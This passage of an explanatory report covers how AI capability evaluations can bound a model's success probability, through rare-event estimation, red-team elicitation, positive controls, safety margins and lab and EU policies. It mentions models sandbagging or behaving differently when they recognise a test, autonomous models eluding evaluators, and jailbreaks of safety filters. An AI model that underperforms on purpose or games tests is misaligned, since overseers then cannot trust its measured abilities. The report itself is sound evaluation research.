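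These curves describe fairly common successes. Each task had five runs, and even if all five failed, the success rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The score on The Last Ones is the share of steps completed, which can keep rising while the probability of finishing the whole attack remains tiny. The study also found that splitting a budget among several shorter runs worked best on question answering and worst on tasks with a persistent environment, so no fixed conversion between more attempts and longer ones applies to all tasks.

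### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so a success is easy to recognise. Writing in Lean adds work, though. An AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

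Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the others solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings, Astra's total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the fixed-budget run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
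|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra's benchmark score of 3% is not its chance of solving any particular problem. If it were, the six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would have had a probability of about 7 × 10^-10. Pooled, the 172 failures suggest an average success rate below about 2%, but three failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. If the success rate on a problem were one in three, three attempts would all fail 30% of the time. Because the attempts differed in budget and settings, even the counts in the table don't estimate a single p.

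Because of a pricing error, the fixed-budget run gives results for two budgets. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the software charged roughly half the eventual rate, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices. Astra also solved problem 1 for $405, so the same 68 attempts give two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because the agent saw the wrong remaining budget and might have paced its work differently if it had seen the right one.

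According to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Astra had failed on at least 12 of the 17 in every attempt Epoch AI made two months earlier. The list includes solutions by any method and at any cost, so it doesn't change the estimate of what Astra could do for $300, but it shows how quickly a claim that "AI can't solve these problems" would have become false.

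## What an upper bound over all plausible setups requires

Astra's failures on the Erdős problems supported a claim about one model, at a few hundred dollars a problem, in August 2026. Any claim that a model can't do a task needs limits of the same kind. Without them, the set of setups S could include a prompt that contains the answer or a scaffold invented ten years from now, and no evidence could bound the maximum success probability.

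The limits that matter most are who the user is, what they can spend, how they reach the model, and how long the claim has to hold. For the five-choice task, an evaluator might choose these:

| Limit | Choice | Effect on S |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone without inside knowledge of the network | Excludes prompts that contain the five answers |
| Budget | $10,000, at ten cents a run | Allows about 100,000 attempts, with any mixture of prompts and scaffolds |
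| Access | The public interface, with temperature 1 and no cutoff | Excludes fine-tuning, other temperatures and edits to the model's activations |
| Period | Six months after release | Excludes techniques that appear later |

These choices also determine ε. If the evaluator will tolerate a 1% chance that such a user ever succeeds in 100,000 attempts, ε is about 10^-7 per attempt. If the 1% has to cover a thousand such users, ε falls to 10^-10. The reference setup's success probability is 1,000 times below the 10^-7 limit. The checking prompt, which also belongs to S, has a success probability about 300,000 times above it.

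### Setups on a list

Suppose the evaluator writes down 20 setups that such a user might try, runs each one 1,000 times and sees no success. For a single setup, the 95% upper limit u solves (1 − u)^1000 = 0.05, which gives 0.30%. To make 20 such limits hold together with 95% confidence, statisticians usually divide the permitted error among them, so that each limit may be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Then

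(1 − u)^1000 = 0.05/20, and u = 0.60%.

The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of setups, so twenty times as many setups only double it here. With a million setups it would be 1.7%. Adding setups raises the limit slowly, but the evaluator still has to run each one 1,000 times.

An inability claim doesn't need the correction for testing multiple setups, because it concerns only the best setup on the list. If that setup succeeded more than 0.30% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, however the other 19 behaved. So 0.30% is a valid upper limit on the best setup's success rate. The correction matters when setups give different results and the evaluator wants all the separate limits to be right at once.

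Both figures assume that the evaluator reports every setup they tested. If they try 200 prompts, discard the ones that worked and list 20 that didn't, they leave out the setups a user would keep.

A limit of 0.30% is also much too high for the user in the example. A setup with p = 10^-5 would pass the 1,000-run test 99% of the time, yet it would give someone with 100,000 attempts a 63% chance of success. To show that p is below 10^-7, the evaluator would need about 30 million runs of each setup, all of them failures, which would cost $3 million per setup at ten cents a run. Rare-event estimators are useful because an evaluator can apply one to every setup on the list.

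These estimators guarantee a lower limit on p but not an upper one. Their estimates are never negative and average p, so by Markov's inequality an estimate exceeds 20p at most 5% of the time. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower limit on p. Multiplying it by 20 doesn't give an upper limit, because nearly every estimate can be too low, as the example of the second route showed. An upper limit at 10^-7 needs a further argument that the sampling reached every common route to success. An evaluator can test this by planting an extra route whose probability they know and checking whether the estimator finds it.

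### Setups drawn from a population

A list of setups covers only those the evaluator thought of. The evaluator can instead define a source of setups, such as the prompts a particular language model writes when someone asks it for help with the task, and draw from it at random. Suppose 59 draws all have success probabilities below some threshold. If more than 5% of the source's setups were above the threshold, the chance of drawing none of them would be less than 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the source's setups exceed the threshold. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 draws, all below the threshold, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

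This calculation assumes that the evaluator can tell for certain whether a setup is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.30% and the test is 1,000 runs without a success, a setup above the threshold can pass up to 5% of the time. Allowing for this error raises the required number of draws from 59 to 62.

The draws also have to be independent, and prompts often aren't, because people write many of them from the same few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, recommends a standard correction, which is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 59 prompts count as about 31 independent ones. The smallest share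 they can rule out then rises from 5% to about 9%. Kaur describes substituting the smaller number as a rough approximation.

However many setups the evaluator draws, the result limits only the share of good setups, not how good the best one is. The sample may contain none of the good ones, as in the earlier example with one good prompt in 100. Users can also draw from the same population, and they usually outnumber evaluators. If the evaluator draws 59 setups and users later draw 941, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 94% chance that a user drew it. This holds for any distribution of success probabilities, as long as no two setups tie for best. Estimating how much better the users' best setup would be requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues, which relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

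A random sample also helps little if it comes from the wrong population. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts.

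### Setups nobody has tried

Statistics alone gives no bound for setups outside both the list and the population. As shown earlier, a tiny success probability under one distribution does not limit the probability under another without a justified assumption linking the two. Kaur makes the same point about test prompts and real users' prompts.

The remaining argument is that capable people searched hard for a setup that works and would probably have found one if it existed. Researchers disagree about how much this can establish.

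Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, mainly because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a model's best performance. They cite a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When another team built a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. They also point out that models can learn from the text in their context, so a model that narrowly fails at every component of a task might pick up what it lacks during a long session.

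Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defends a bound for a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its environment changes. The developer has a red team play the attackers it worries about. If the red team is at least as capable as those attackers, its best result is an upper bound on theirs. For example, 100 full-time contractors could stand in for terrorists acting alone, since the contractors are probably both more numerous and more skilled. If outsiders publish a better scaffold, the red team can read about it too. Redwood Research accepts that no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which matters when the weights are public and anyone can keep improving the setup for years.

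Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies which setups its claim covers. Barnett and Thiergart deny that testing can bound what a model could do under all conditions, while the Redwood post claims a bound only for particular people in a fixed deployment. Barnett and Thiergart accept the same principle for misuse, where evaluators only have to do better than the attackers. They suggest giving evaluators fine-tuning access and versions of the model without safety training, which would give them an advantage over attackers only as long as nobody steals the weights.

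The sources still disagree about whether anyone can meet the condition in practice. The Redwood post treats it as a fairly simple comparison of labour and skills. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out abilities. They add that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose best methods are secret. For the five-choice task, the 100 contractors could plausibly cover a user with $10,000, but it would be much harder to argue that they cover an intelligence agency.

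A developer can test the condition directly by comparing its red team with outsiders. Anthropic did this for its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had paid hundreds of outside participants to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's protections, and set a goal of matching their collective findings with an internal method. In October 2026 it reported that an automated red-teaming system had met the goal. The comparison covered attacks on the filters that block help with biological weapons, so it is more relevant to how well Anthropic can get past a filter than to how well it can find out what a model can do. The participants had also responded to a public offer of money, and may not resemble a state programme. Still, such a result is better evidence than the number of contractors.

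The argument about effort is weakest when the concern is the model's own behaviour. A model that pursues its own goals could build tools, write notes for itself and use abilities that no evaluator thought to look for, so the skill of human attackers no longer limits S. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers should state and defend separately for misuse and for autonomous behaviour. Outside experts would review the defence, and regulators could require development to stop if the experts found it inadequate for a high-risk system. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption may be defensible for misuse but see no current way to defend it for autonomy.

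### What a failed search is worth

Kaur's preprint offers a way to put a number on effort. Suppose a red team searches for a setup that makes the model succeed and finds none. The value of this failure depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure finds the ability in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it reports the ability in a model that lacks it. After a failed search, the odds that the model has the ability change by the factor

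(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. An evaluator who started at even odds would end at nine to one against the ability. Kaur reports this as log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, where one bit is a twofold change in the odds. Suppose a fixed list of harmful prompts drew a bad answer from the riskier model once in 1,000 tries and from the safer model once in 2,000. The list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

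The difference between q₁ and q₀ matters more than the size of q₁. If both are 0.9, a failed search provides no evidence, because the procedure is equally likely to report the ability whether or not the model has it. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five failed searches provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one did in the earlier example. Expert best-of-N, described earlier, can have this problem because its q₀ can be high.

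To measure q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Password-locked models can serve because the experimenters know which ability they hid. Suppose the procedure finds the ability in 27 of 30 campaigns on such models and raises a false alarm in 3 of 30 on models that lack it. The best estimates are then 0.9 for q₁ and 0.1 for q₀, but at one-sided 95% limits q₁ could be as low as 0.76 and q₀ as high as 0.24. With those values, a failed search lowers the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of about three instead of nine.

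Kaur insists that one adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply. Counting the prompts separately would turn 3.17 bits into 317. An independent repetition has to use a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from earlier campaigns.

The same confusion of units can occur with a fixed set of prompts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a more harmful answer than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt. These figures can be used to estimate the share of prompts that lead to such an answer, between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence, but not the share of answers that are more harmful, and answers are what users receive.

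Even separate campaigns may share a blind spot. A q₁ of 0.9 could mean that every search has a one-in-ten chance of missing by bad luck, in which case three failures shift the odds by a factor of 9³, or 729. It could also mean that the procedure always finds nine kinds of hidden ability and never finds the tenth, in which case the second and third searches add no evidence. Teams that have read the same papers and use the same scaffolds are likely to share some blind spots, so an evaluator who multiplies the factors should explain why the misses are unrelated.

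The choice of control matters just as much. Abilities hidden behind a password may be unusually easy to recover. For the five-choice claim, the right control is a model whose best setup succeeds slightly more often than once in ten million attempts. A procedure could find an ability that shows up in half of all runs and still be unable to detect this one. To detect it, the red team would need a rare-event estimator to compare candidate setups, and q₁ would then include the estimator's failures.

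Kaur also points out that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a q₁ measured on a cooperative control is too high for the model under evaluation, and the failed search is weaker evidence than the formula indicates. Kaur uses the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 only as illustrations and doesn't present them as estimates for any real red team. The formula still shows what current reports leave out. Kaur notes that companies routinely build reference models with the relevant ability but almost never publish how often their procedures bring it out.

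How much evidence to demand depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur's rule is that the combined factor should be at most 1/(L × O), where L is how many times as bad it is to release a dangerous model as to delay a release unnecessarily, and O is the prior odds that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, the factor has to be at most 1/100. At 0.9 and 0.1, each failed campaign contributes a factor of 1/9, so two give 1/81 and three give 1/729, and the evaluator needs three.

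### Safety margins

A red team doesn't have to find the best setup if the evaluator leaves a large enough gap between the highest success rate the team found and the rate that would be dangerous. The Redwood post calls this gap a safety margin. In the five-choice task, if the red team's best setup succeeds once in ten billion attempts and the limit is one in ten million, the margin is a factor of 1,000.

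That is less generous than it sounds, because the prompt that improved only two of the five picks raised the success probability 2,500-fold. The buffer-overflow result suggests that larger jumps are possible. Its rise from 5% to 71% multiplied the odds of success by about 47. If a new scaffold did the same for each pick in the five-choice task, the chance of a correct pick would rise from 1% to 32%, and the chance of completing the whole task would rise from 10^-10 to about 0.3%, a 33-million-fold increase. This is a pessimistic case, since few scaffolds help equally at every step, but it suggests that evaluators should consider the number of difficult steps when they set margins.

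An evaluator could also set the margin from experience, by comparing the best success probability they found at release on each of many earlier tasks with the best that anyone found in the following six months. If the probability rose by less than some factor R in all of 59 independent cases, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of such cases exceed R. This is the same calculation as for randomly drawn setups, and it also assumes that the next model and task resemble the earlier ones, which a new method of training agents could suddenly make false.

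Margins also shrink as techniques improve, so the Redwood post recommends repeating the evaluation at intervals and treating the deployment as fixed in between. This works only while the developer controls the weights. If an evaluation reveals a problem, the developer can restrict access to a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

Some companies have defined a margin in training compute. Evaluators look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and if they find none, they assume that a certain amount of further scaling is safe. Barnett and Thiergart note that Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's first framework both relied explicitly on such a "safety buffer", and they object that precursor and dangerous abilities might arrive together. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that a review in October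 2024 found that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer then in force. The company acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions about such a buffer, and that it had used empirical observations and rough predictions instead.

The same review found that some evaluations had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. A margin that assumed competent elicitation would also have had to cover the effect of those omissions.

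### Elicitation standards in law and company policy

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets a standard for elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of potential misuse actors and the way the company expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its computation per task, tools and scaffold.

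This implies a class that includes both the setups likely attackers could build and those ordinary use will produce. The class grows as the state of the art advances. The difficult part is showing that a company's methods "match" an attacker's, and Kaur's q₁, measured on a suitable control, is one way a company could do so. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

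Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, defines its thresholds largely by actor. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the actors are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the actor is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes, and the test is whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic includes harm through its products and stolen weights, and for the novel-weapons threshold also modified weights. The class of setups for a well-resourced team therefore includes fine-tuning and altered decoding settings, even though the public interface allows neither.

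Anthropic plans to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, which gives each claim a natural period. Its policy requires each report to include the results of capability evaluations but doesn't prescribe how hard the evaluators must try. Anthropic says it can't yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. An outside reader therefore knows whom the claim covers but has to judge the quality of the search from each report. The thresholds also concern what people can do with a model's help, so a complete setup would include the person, and the relevant p is the chance that the person and model succeed together.

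OpenAI is more cautious about what one round of testing can show. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real-world use and misuse. That wording implies a very broad class of setups, covering everything users might do with the model after release, with no stated end date. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, objects that the whole purpose of these evaluations is to obtain an upper bound. Both points are sound, because a single failed search can't establish a ceiling but a decision to release a model relies on one. The company therefore has to get the ceiling another way, such as from a safety margin, repeated tests or restrictions on access.

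In May, when it published a separate document relating its practices to the EU Code and Californian law, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

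Google DeepMind's original 2024 framework relied on a buffer between precursor and dangerous abilities, so a negative result had to cover models that the company hadn't trained yet, up to the next scheduled evaluation. The class of setups S then contains new weights as well as new prompts and scaffolds. A success probability measured on the current checkpoint can't bound p for a later one without an assumption about how abilities grow with training. Barnett and Thiergart consider that assumption poorly supported.

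### Rewriting an overclaim

An evaluator who writes that "the model succeeds less than once in a billion attempts, so it lacks the capability" omits the setup and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the success rate. The checking prompt refutes any broad claim about the five-choice agent, so this example assumes the prompt had no effect. The evidence could then support one of three claims, depending on how much work the evaluator has done. All the numbers are invented.

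With a rare-event estimate for the reference setup alone, the evaluator can write:

> In the setup recorded below, the agent completes the task in about one attempt in ten billion. This estimate assumes that our sampling did not miss a common route to success. It does not cover any other prompt, scaffold or decoding settings.

This is enough for an operator who will run exactly that setup.

If the evaluator has also tested other setups, a broader claim is available, at a much higher success rate:

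> We ran each of the 20 setups listed below 1,000 times and saw no success, so with 95% confidence none of them succeeds more than 0.30% of the time. We also drew 62 prompts independently at random from the source described below and ran each 1,000 times, again without success. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the prompts from that source succeed more than 0.30% of the time. A setup we did not test may succeed more often.

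The upper bound rose from about 10^-10 to 3 × 10^-3 because the evaluator used direct sampling to cover more setups. Applying a rare-event estimator to each setup could lower it again, if the evaluator also states the assumption about missed routes.

The strongest claim covers a whole class of users, and it needs a red team and positive controls:

> We judge that someone with $10,000, access through the public interface and no inside knowledge of the network is unlikely to find a setup that succeeds more than once in ten million attempts within six months of release. Three separate teams, each with a larger budget and a rare-event estimator, found no such setup. The same procedure found one in 27 of 30 campaigns on models we built to have one, and raised a false alarm in 3 of 30 on models we built without one. Starting from even odds, and using cautious values for both rates, we put the chance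 that such a setup exists at about 3%. This assumes that the teams miss setups independently of one another and that the model did not deliberately underperform during the tests. We will withdraw the claim if the weights leak or the interface gives users more control.

The 3% chance that such a setup exists comes from three failed searches, each of which divides the odds by about three. A reader who thinks the model probably has the ability can start from higher odds and repeat the calculation. If the teams share all their blind spots, the three searches provide about as much evidence as one, and the chance rises to about 24%.
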